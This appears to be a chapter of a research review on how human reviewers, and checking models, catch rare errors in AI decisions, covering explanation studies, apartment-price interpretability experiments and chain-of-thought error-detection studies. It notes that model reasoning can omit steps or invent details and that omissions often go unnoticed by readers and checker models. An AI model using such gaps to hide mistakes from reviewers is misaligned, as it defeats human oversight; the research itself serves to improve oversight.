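Most reviewers are probably closer to the vehicle situation, even when a better rule exists. People in the robot study had every case in front of them, correctly labeled, and a quarter of the cases were exceptions, yet only about a third of the explainers found the better rule. A reviewer who reads 40 decisions picked at random from 1,000 that include 10 failures has only about a 6% chance of seeing two or more failures, and one failure is rarely enough to reveal a pattern. An investigator who has collected twenty known failures has a much better chance of finding a pattern, so trying to explain them is likely to be worthwhile.

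### When the rule with exceptions is the expected one

Explainers do not always prefer the rule without exceptions. In one experiment by Walker and colleagues, 36 five-year-olds watched eight blocks go onto a machine that sometimes played music. The four blocks that set off the music had a blue band, and the other four had a yellow one. Size was a less reliable guide, because three of the four working blocks were large and three of the four others were small. Half of the children explained each result and half only reported it. The children then answered two test questions in which they had to choose between colour and size. Those who had explained relied more on size, going by colour on an average of 1.22 of the two questions, compared with 1.78 for those who had reported.

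This is probably because five-year-olds expect large, heavy things to have more effect. In a separate experiment, colour and size both predicted the outcome every time, and the children who explained favoured size more than the others did.

Walker and colleagues also calculated what the children should have concluded if they had weighed their expectations and the evidence correctly. From the guesses of another group of children, they estimated that a child starts out 51% sure that large blocks work the machine, with the other 49% split equally between small, blue and yellow blocks. They also estimated that a child allows a 6% chance that any given block will break the true rule. The size rule therefore starts out about three times as likely as the blue rule. Each exception to the size rule divides that ratio by 0.94/0.06, or about 16, so two exceptions divide it by about 245. The blue rule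 ends up roughly 78 times as likely as the size rule, with a probability of 98.7%. By this standard, the children who explained held on to their expectations too strongly.

Most of these children began by explaining the results by size. When the fifth and sixth blocks broke the size rule, 44% of the children switched to explaining them by colour. The last two blocks fitted the size rule, and explanations based on size became more common again. There were only 18 children, and the researchers didn't test this pattern statistically. A reviewer who notices the kettle and then reads a run of ordinary refusals might similarly drift back to the thirty-day account.

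Adults also use what they already know when they explain. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, gave 407 students a new set of robots that could be sorted perfectly either by their feet or by which antenna was shorter. Some students saw nonsense names for the two types, and others saw the labels "outdoor" and "indoor", which make the feet seem relevant. With the meaningful labels, 61% of explainers sorted new robots by their feet, compared with 30% of students who studied freely. With the nonsense names, 32% of explainers and 36% of free-study students sorted by feet, and most explainers used the antennae.

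Explainers who found one of these rules were less likely than other students to have also found the other. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 554 people and four patterns to find. In a third, boxes marked "unknown" hid the relevant feature on two of the eight robots, and explainers with meaningful labels still relied on the pattern that matched the labels more than any other group did. A summary of a model's behaviour might have the same influence as a meaningful label. If a reviewer has read that the model enforces a thirty-day limit and then asks why it refused a customer, the limit is the answer that comes to mind, and the reviewer may not look for another.

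The effect has limits. In a fourth experiment, some participants learned that the robots had been labelled "outdoor" or "indoor" by coin flip. Explaining no longer led these participants to favour the feature that matched the label when they sorted new robots. They seem to have recognised that the labels carried no information about the robots.

### Finding a rule and judging one

Apart from the ratings of the creature explanations, all of these experiments asked people to come up with a rule. Reviewers often start with a rule and have to judge whether it holds. Brockbank and Walker (2022) tested the two activities separately in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*.

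Participants saw eight fishing lures, each made of two shapes, and learned which ones caught fish. Lures with a pointy shape at the bottom always did. After each lure, half of the participants explained the result and the other half described the lure. In the first experiment, with 86 students, 51% of the explainers found a correct rule, compared with 19% of the describers.

In the second experiment, 164 students went through the same lures but, instead of stating a rule, rated eight rules written by the researchers on a scale from 1 to 100, with all the evidence still on the screen. Explainers gave the correct rule 81 on average and describers 85, which is not a significant difference. Two of the other rules are especially relevant to reviewers because they sounded plausible but were wrong about two of the eight lures. One was that a lure catches fish if its top looks like a fish's body.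 Explainers rated this rule at 45 and describers at 39, which is also not a significant difference. Both groups gave lower ratings to rules that fitted less of the evidence.

This is probably the best reason from the psychology research to doubt that asking why will make reviewers miss exceptions. If explaining affects only which rules people think of, a reviewer who already has the rule and can see the relevant cases should judge that rule about as well whether or not they look for an explanation.

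But the result may not cover everything a reviewer does. Participants could see all the evidence and knew every outcome, which made the rules fairly easy to judge. Brockbank and Walker suggest that explaining may matter more when judging is harder, and they cite an earlier study that used statistical problems, in which explaining did seem to affect how people judged ideas. The experiment also had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about as big as a small one found in the first experiment. Finally, participants judged rules after producing their own explanations. Brockbank and Walker say that explanations from someone else, such as a teacher, might still change how people judge a rule, and a reviewer who reads a model's rationale is also getting an explanation they didn't produce.

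Besides judging a rule, a reviewer has to come up with possibilities that the rationale doesn't mention, and explaining does influence that step. Someone checking the kettle refusal, for example, has to realize that "3/11" might mean 3 November. Asking why could help by leading the reviewer to the date, or hurt by leading back to the thirty-day limit.

### The question behind the explanation

What a person finds by asking why depends partly on the alternative they have in mind. Someone who asks why Alex ate the cake may want to know why Alex, and not somebody else, ate it, or why Alex ate the cake and not the fruit. Explanations that answer such questions are called contrastive. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo studied 340 adults who could best predict an outcome by noticing several imperfect patterns of different kinds. Participants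 who committed to one contrast when they explained were less likely to find the other patterns.

A reviewer could have the same difficulty. Asking why the model refused this customer and not the previous one directs attention to differences between the two requests, such as how long each customer waited. Asking why the model dated the purchase to March and not November would direct attention to the receipt, but a reviewer would only ask that after noticing that the model had used March.

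When people read a contrastive explanation instead of producing one, someone else has chosen the contrast. This can help if the contrast is well chosen. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a benefit from AI explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. It also cites research in which clinicians wanted an AI system to compare its suggestions with the existing standard of care. In the refund shop, however, a model that misread the date would have no basis for offering "March and not November" as the contrast. It would more likely explain why the request was late rather than on time, which repeats its mistake.

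### Overgeneralizing without explaining

People may also overgeneralize when they aren't trying to explain anything. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue in *Generalization Bias in Science* that people, including scientists, automatically and often unintentionally extend what they know about some cases to a whole group.

Part of the argument is that people have to leave out most qualifications because nobody could keep track of every exception. To work out which of 100 people a claim applies to, someone would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ ways of dividing them up, which is more than 10³⁰. Sorting people by a few traits reduces the number, but it grows quickly with each added trait. Three yes-or-no traits give 8 kinds of people and 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing them, while five traits give 32 kinds and more than four billion ways.

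They also cite experiments in which Sutherland and colleagues asked people to memorise statements that many animals of an invented kind had some feature. Participants later misremembered 63.5% of these statements as being about the kind in general. Giving them a second, distracting task made no significant difference, which suggests that the change happens without deliberate thought. The participants read the statements but did not explain them.

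This view only partly conflicts with the idea that explaining causes overgeneralization, because Peters and colleagues think, partly based on evidence from Williams and colleagues, that explaining strengthens the automatic tendency. The robot study complicates this, because 40 of the 75 people who only described the robots settled for a rule with two exceptions, compared with 14 of the 75 explainers. If people readily settle for such rules without explaining, taking rationales away from reviewers would not stop them from overgeneralizing.

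The wording of a summary could by itself mislead reviewers. Cimpian and colleagues, whose work Peters and colleagues also describe, told people about invented animals called lorches. People who heard that 30% of lorches had a certain feature tended to accept the statement that lorches have it. But when people heard the general statement first, they assumed that over 90% of lorches had the feature. So a writer who saw a model refuse late requests in a minority of cases could honestly report that "the model refuses late requests", and a reviewer could read this as a rule with hardly any exceptions.

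## The apartment-price experiments

In three of the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people who could see exactly how a model worked caught fewer of its mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Their 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked read about it and never had to explain anything, which puts them closer to reviewers than the people who learned about vehicles or robots.

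### One set of prices, four displays

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. One version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The researchers fitted both versions to apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York City between 2013 and 2015, and each accounted for 82% of the variation in price. The two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments in the experiment.

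Participants in four groups each used one version of the model, either with its coefficients shown or as a black box, which hid the model's workings except for which features it used. A fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment. The four displays came with the same prices, so any difference between the groups that used them had to come from the display.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online in the United States. They practised on ten apartments, and for each one they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate, but didn't learn the real price.

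Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms and were exceptions to the pricing formula. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, which works well when extra bathrooms mean a bigger home but overprices a small apartment with several. One of the two was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature version priced it at $1.2 million and the eight-feature version at $1.1 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, and both versions showed $1.5 million.

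### Results for ordinary apartments

These are the average gaps for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment:

| Display | Guess of the model's price, compared with the model's price | Own estimate, compared with the model's price | Own estimate, compared with the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Coefficients visible, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
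| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two coefficients were much better at predicting what the model would do, but they didn't follow it more closely. In a planned comparison with people who had the eight-feature black box, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they strayed from the model's price (p = .5). Having a model helped everyone, but participants would have done better still by copying it, since its average error was about $180,000.

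On the ordinary apartments, the two groups who saw coefficients strayed slightly further from the model's price than the two black-box groups did (p = .016). This helps to rule out the explanation that people responded as they did to the odd apartments simply because seeing the coefficients made them trust the model more. If it had, they should have stayed closer to its price on the ordinary apartments as well. The people who saw two coefficients did say they were more confident in the model than those with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect this.

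### The apartment with three bathrooms

For the invented apartment, people who saw two coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average, $20,000 below the model's price. The averages for the other three groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. The groups that saw coefficients, taken together, stayed closer to the model's price than people with a black-box model did (p = .003). People without a model gave lower estimates than people who had one.

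The results for the apartment with two bathrooms were less clear. All four groups strayed about equally far from the model's price (p = .38), but the people who saw coefficients were further from the real price (p < .001). These measures can differ because an estimate can stray from the model's price in the direction away from the real price, as an estimate of $1.4 million does. People without a model came closest to the real price, although they did worst on the ordinary apartments.

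Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. This time they predicted in advance that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting the model, especially for the odder apartment, which had three bathrooms. The prediction held for that apartment (p < .001). When the model's price was $150,000, people who saw two coefficients estimated $146,000 on average, while the other groups' averages ranged from $122,000 to $136,000. For the apartment with two bathrooms, the difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's was not significant (p = .069).

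The experiments measured how far people moved away from a bad price, not how many people noticed it was bad. An average of $1.48 million could mean that nearly everyone accepted the price, or that some people lowered it and others raised it. Someone who habitually takes a little off every price would also seem to have corrected the odd ones. To get a hit rate, the researchers would have had to count how many people passed a threshold on the odd apartments, such as an estimate at least $200,000 below the model's price. The share who passed it on apartments the model had priced well would be the false-alarm rate. The errors were also unusual but not rare, since two odd apartments in twelve is a much higher proportion than 10 failures in 1,000 outputs.

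### Estimating the price first

In the third experiment, 999 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they were told about the model. They then went through the apartments again. For each one, they saw their earlier estimate, then the model's price, and gave a final estimate. Showing the model's coefficients no longer significantly affected how well people corrected the model, either for the apartment with two bathrooms (p = .34) or for the one with three (p = .85).

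Estimating first did not make people ignore the model. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards it, a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's price of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 300,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.75. On the ordinary apartments, the average was 0.64 in both groups that saw the model's coefficients, 0.55 in the group with the two-feature black box and 0.60 in the group with the eight-feature one. Overall, the people who saw coefficients gave the model somewhat more weight (p = .001), but they corrected its unusual errors about as well as the others did.

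This is encouraging for anyone designing a review procedure, but the experiment did not randomly assign people to estimate first or not. It also differed from the earlier experiments in that participants practised on three apartments instead of ten, did so without the model, and never had to guess what it would predict. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

The timing of the first estimate may matter too. In a smaller trial run, participants estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. Those who saw two coefficients soon began to give first estimates closer to the model's price, before seeing it (p < .001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the formula and were applying it themselves, so in the main experiment they collected all the first estimates before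 introducing the model. A reviewer who has spent a morning reading a model's reasons might also start applying them, and would then no longer be giving an independent judgement even when asked to decide first.

### Marking the odd apartments

The fourth experiment tested whether a notice would help. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature version, with or without visible coefficients, and did not have to guess the model's price. Half of them saw a notice in red above each odd apartment, which pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One of the odd apartments was the 726-square-foot one from before. The other was even odder, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were as follows:

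| Display | 726 square feet (model's price $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model's price $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible, no notice | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no notice | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, notice | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, notice | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a notice, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people with a black box, by about $110,000 on each apartment (p < .001 for both). With a notice, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to a non-significant $50,000 for the smaller one (p = .10). A rough calculation from the published averages and test results suggests that the notice narrowed the gap by about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment but only about 1.4 for the smaller one, where the change could be due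 to chance. The notice also led people with a black box to lower their estimates, which suggests that some of them had missed the problem too.

A notice in a real review system would be less reliable than the one in the experiment, which appeared on both odd apartments and no others because the researchers had chosen those apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but did not test one. If such a detector marked 8 of the 10 failures among 1,000 refund decisions and 5% of the sound decisions, the reviewer would see about 58 notices. Only about one in seven would point to a failure, and the reviewer might start to ignore them.

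A decision can also be mistaken when the case looks ordinary. Three bathrooms in a tiny apartment look odd to anyone who thinks about it, but "3/11" is normal on a receipt, so a detector that looks for rare combinations of features would probably not flag the kettle case. A more specific notice could mark every date that makes sense with either the day or the month first, but someone would have to know about the problem to write it.

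### Too much information, or a rule that people trusted

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients caused information overload, meaning that the extra numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment's features and made people less likely to notice the bathrooms. They point out that in the first two experiments, the people who saw eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's price. This group also deviated most from the model's prices on ordinary apartments and made slightly larger errors than the others.

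In both experiments, however, the people who saw only two coefficients stayed closest to the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, their average was at least $100,000 higher than that of any other group, including the people who saw eight. Overload alone would predict the opposite, since an odd apartment should be harder to notice among eight coefficients than among two.

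The researchers suggest that the answer may be anchoring, people's tendency to stay near a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, each person's guess of the price the model would predict stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Someone who saw two coefficients could work out a price of about $1.5 million and then stay near it. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower number to anchor on.

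Anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation, because visible coefficients still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed. But that experiment left out the eight-feature version, so it can't show whether more coefficients would have done more harm without the guesses.

People may also have accepted the price because they had a rule that produced it. Two coefficients are easy to remember and apply, and anyone who checks the arithmetic gets the model's price. This would explain why such a simple display did harm, and it fits the trial run in which people began using the formula before they saw the model's price. It would be a kind of overgeneralization, though not necessarily the kind in the vehicle experiment, where people had to find a rule for themselves. The researchers neither asked the apartment participants to explain the prices nor recorded what they were thinking.

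The notice and the early estimates don't show whether people were distracted by numbers or relying on a rule, because directing attention to the apartment would help in either case. The statistics don't settle the question either. If overload were the cause, visible coefficients should have done more harm with eight features, but the difference between the versions was not significant in either experiment (p = .069 and p = .13). The measure also ignored direction, so it counted an estimate of $1.7 million as a correction of $200,000. The researchers switched to a measure that accounted for direction in the fourth experiment.

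The results are evidence against overload as the only cause, and they are compatible with people overgeneralizing from a rule they read. A better test would drop the guesses and add a display with as many numbers but no formula, such as the building's past maintenance fees. If people missed the odd apartments as often with this display as with the coefficients, overload would be the better explanation. Overgeneralization would be the better explanation if they missed them only with the coefficients.

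### From a price formula to a refund

The coefficients were a completely accurate explanation because the model was just the formula, so the harm didn't come from a misleading explanation. A language model's rationale may be misleading, which could increase the harm.

A similar display for the kettle might read "254 days since purchase, limit 30 days, refuse". For a purchase on 11 March, the count is correct and the refusal follows from it. A reviewer who checks these steps will find nothing wrong, because the mistake happened earlier, when the model read the receipt. A reviewer who sees only the refusal has no steps to check and may be more likely to look at the receipt. The refusal will surprise a reviewer who has already read the request, counted 17 days and decided to approve it. But a reviewer would have to work through 1,000 requests this way to find 10 failures.

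The participants were members of the public who used the model for one short session. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results might differ with experts, other tasks or more complex models. An experienced estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in 726 square feet, whatever else was on the screen. Expertise would help less with a failure that looks ordinary, such as a misread date.

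## Finding errors in a model's chain of thought

In the apartment experiments, the explanation was accurate but the model's price was wrong. A chain of thought can itself be flawed, because a model can skip a step, contradict itself or make something up, and a reviewer who reads it may catch the problem. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people catch such flaws. Like real reviewers, the participants read reasoning that a model had written, but errors were not rare in any of the experiments.

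### Three kinds of planted error

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people online and gave each a single chain of thought, along with a picture and a short description of a social situation. The reasoning ended in a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

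The researchers started with chains written by OpenAI's GPT-4V and checked by annotators. They left some unchanged and inserted one error into each of the others. Suppose a picture shows a woman eating a sandwich from the office fridge, with a colleague's name on the wrapper. A chain with an omission might reach a verdict without mentioning the name. A chain with a contradiction might mention the name but later treat the sandwich as hers. A chain with an invented detail might add that the colleague is watching.

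| Chain of thought | Share of readers who flagged an error | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

For omissions, the sensitivity is z(39.4%) − z(15.5%) = −0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75. The false-alarm rate comes from the clean chains and is the same for all three errors, so the differences in d′ come entirely from the hit rates. Someone with a d′ of 0.75 who saw a clean chain and a flawed one side by side would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time. With a d′ of 1.5, it would be about 86%. (These values pool people with different thresholds for flagging, so a typical individual's d′ was probably somewhat higher.)

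Omissions are probably harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needed and then see that it isn't there. Readers may also supply the missing step themselves. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they disagreed that there was an error rather than failing to notice it.

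### When the verdict looks right

People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a clean chain. Their average trust was 3.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 for the clean chains and 1.99 for people who had flagged the error. After reading a chain with an omission, 27.5% of people both missed it and reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other errors. (An appendix to the paper puts the figure for omissions higher, at 35% to 42%.)

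People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to flag an error (r = −0.29). This correlation could run in either direction, since spotting an error may turn a reader against the verdict, and liking the verdict may stop a reader from looking for errors. Fortunately, the researchers prepared both a right and a wrong verdict for every scenario, where "right" means that it matched the label in the collection of scenarios they used. Comparing the two shows what the verdict itself did:

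| Chain of thought | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

People flagged fewer flawed chains when the verdict was right, but they also flagged far fewer clean ones. A verdict that looked right seems to have made them more reluctant to flag anything, but no worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Their d′ was slightly higher, although the 4% false-alarm rate probably represents only about four people. The 27% rate for wrong verdicts may overstate the false alarms, because a reader who thinks a verdict is wrong has some reason to suspect the reasoning behind it.

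This reluctance still matters for a reviewer because it lowered the hit rate for contradictions from 82% to 55%. The kettle refusal also looks correct, so a reviewer would probably read the reasoning behind it as leniently as participants read the reasoning for correct verdicts.

### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how confident each chain sounded by changing a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "seems", and confident ones used words like "definitely" and "without doubt". People flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone made no significant difference to their agreement or trust.

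The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. However, these rates seem to include the clean chains, since they average about 46% and the flawed chains alone averaged 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests the confident tone did cause people to miss some real errors.

Explicit statements of confidence had a different effect in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-eight people read answers to simple factual questions, each with a sound or flawed rationale. Some rationales ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some ended with a doubtful one, and the rest had neither. Participants accepted 96% of the answers with a confident ending, 91% of those with neither and 84% of those with a doubtful ending.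 A whole sentence about certainty may be harder to overlook than a few adverbs.

Participants in this experiment accepted 86% of the answers that came with flawed rationales, compared with 94% of the others. This is not necessarily over-reliance, because it makes sense to accept a correct answer even if its rationale is flawed. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the rationale places Miami in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct. The flaw matters more to a reviewer who wants to predict how the model will answer the next question.

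Tone would be little help with the kettle, because a misread date would probably appear in the rationale as plainly as a correct one.

### Models miss omissions too

If people overlook omissions, a second model could check the reasoning instead. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest available. Each model caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details.

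Repeating the check didn't solve the problem. When the researchers ran a check five times on each of 50 chains with an omission, 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five runs. In the same test, every run caught every contradiction.

The wording of the prompt made more difference:

| Instruction to the checking model | Clean chains flagged | Omissions flagged | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
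| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 0.3 |
| Look for any of three defined kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 1.6 |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 50% | 90% | 1.3 |

Defining the errors made the model much better at finding omissions. Telling it to also check for missing premises mostly made it flag more of everything, but it caught fewer contradictions (82% instead of 98%). Whoever wrote the better prompts already knew what kind of error to expect, as with the instruction about licence plates in the vehicle task. The human participants had only the general question and might also have done better with definitions, but the experiment did not test this.

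### An omission and an exception are different things

A rationale can hide an exception by leaving out a step. For example, the model's reason for refusing the kettle omits the date it took from the receipt. If people generally overlook missing steps, they will probably overlook this one.

But omissions were the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the six models' unedited reasoning, reported in roughly 56% to 68% of chains. A smaller check found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains, so the higher figures may be shares of the errors and not of the chains. Either way, omissions are common, and most are probably harmless. A reviewer who flagged every rationale without a date would flag hundreds of sound refusals along with the kettle case.

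The experiment also differs from a reviewer's work in ways that limit what it can show about overgeneralization. Each participant read only one chain, so nobody could learn a rule from many ordinary cases and then apply it to a new one. The researchers also asked directly whether there was an error, which probably made participants look harder than they would in routine review.

Everyone in the experiment read some reasoning, so the results can't show whether reading it made people worse at judging the verdict. To find out, researchers need a group that sees only the answer.

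### Answers with and without reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included such a group. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

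| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 |
| Answer and chain of thought | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the chain of thought accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of people who read arguments for and against the answer. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

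These figures are rough, because each group had 25 people and each rate is based on about 100 judgements. People shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers seven points less often, a difference of only about one standard error. The chain of thought's benefit for right answers was almost 15 points, which is a little over two standard errors, and less than that after allowing for each person judging several answers. There was no sign that reading a chain of thought hid errors, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

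Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they rated the chain of thought as helpful, and 36% of the time when they rated it as unhelpful. Their judgments were correct less often when they found the reasoning helpful (56%) than when they didn't (67%). Some people may have treated reasoning they could follow as a sign that the answer was right. Others may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

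The participants could check an answer only by reading about it. A reviewer at the refund shop can look at the receipt, so a good rationale could help just by directing the reviewer to it.

### Six layouts for the same reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared ways of presenting reasoning. They used arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in six formats, and planted errors in some of the solutions. The formats were a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, several separate attempts followed by a majority vote, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, and a general template filled in for the problem.

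In the error-finding task, each of 50 students looked at one problem in all six formats. They had to name the step that contained an error, or say that there was no error or that they couldn't tell. Afterwards they chose the format they found most helpful overall.

| Format | Flawed versions flagged | Correct versions flagged | Right step, when people named one | Chosen as most helpful (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
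| Bare answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 11 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 7 |

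Participants flagged nearly all the flawed versions in every format, so the reasoning made no visible difference to whether they noticed an error. This may be because they saw the same problem six times, and someone who had read a correct version could recognise a wrong answer in the next one without following the steps. Reviewers rarely have several versions of a decision to compare, so the high hit rates probably don't apply to them. The task also differed from a search for rare failures because about four in ten versions contained an error.

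The format did seem to affect whether people could locate the error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, 21 of the 22 people who named a step chose the right one, compared with 12 of 21 for the plan format. The figure for the bare answer means little because that format shows hardly any steps to choose from. The differences in false alarms are much less certain, since the best and worst formats differed by only three people.

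Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that didn't help them. The plan format is the clearest example. More participants chose it than any other format as the most helpful overall and as the one that gave them most confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. They also said they were less likely to check an answer in this format than in any other. But participants were partly right about what helped. They most often picked plain step-by-step reasoning as the easiest format for detecting incorrect steps, and smaller questions as the easiest for locating them, and they located errors well in both.

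### Which step mattered

In a separate task, the students often disagreed about which step in each solution was most important. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can identify which earlier steps a model's later steps depended on. The study used chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the original had depended on the deleted one.

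Eighty people then answered 50 questions, each time picking which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got half the questions right. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

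One question helps explain why the task was so hard. The problem is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was that this depends on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model began its next step differently. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but that sentence didn't matter, presumably because the same information was still in the problem itself.

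So the test partly measures whether people can predict which filler phrases steer a model's writing. Someone who can't do that may still find a mistake in the arithmetic. The models had solved every problem correctly, so the experiment did not test whether people find rare or common errors.

The result is more worrying for a reviewer who wants to know why a model did something. Suppose the chain of thought for the kettle mentions both the thirty-day limit and the customer's three previous refunds. The reviewer will probably conclude that the model refused because of the limit, but Levy and colleagues' findings suggest that the text alone is a poor guide to which of the two led to the refusal. Rerunning the request without the previous refunds would be a better test.

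### Supervising coding agents by the plan

Developers who use coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks, can read the agent's plan, its reasoning, its test results and the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they do in practice. The developers rarely followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed it.

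Other users may read more. In a small study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users of reasoning models said they sometimes or often review chains of thought. However, these users had volunteered for a study about finding errors in reasoning.

When checking finished work, several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. Others took passing tests to mean that the code was correct. Developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library. But one developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects.

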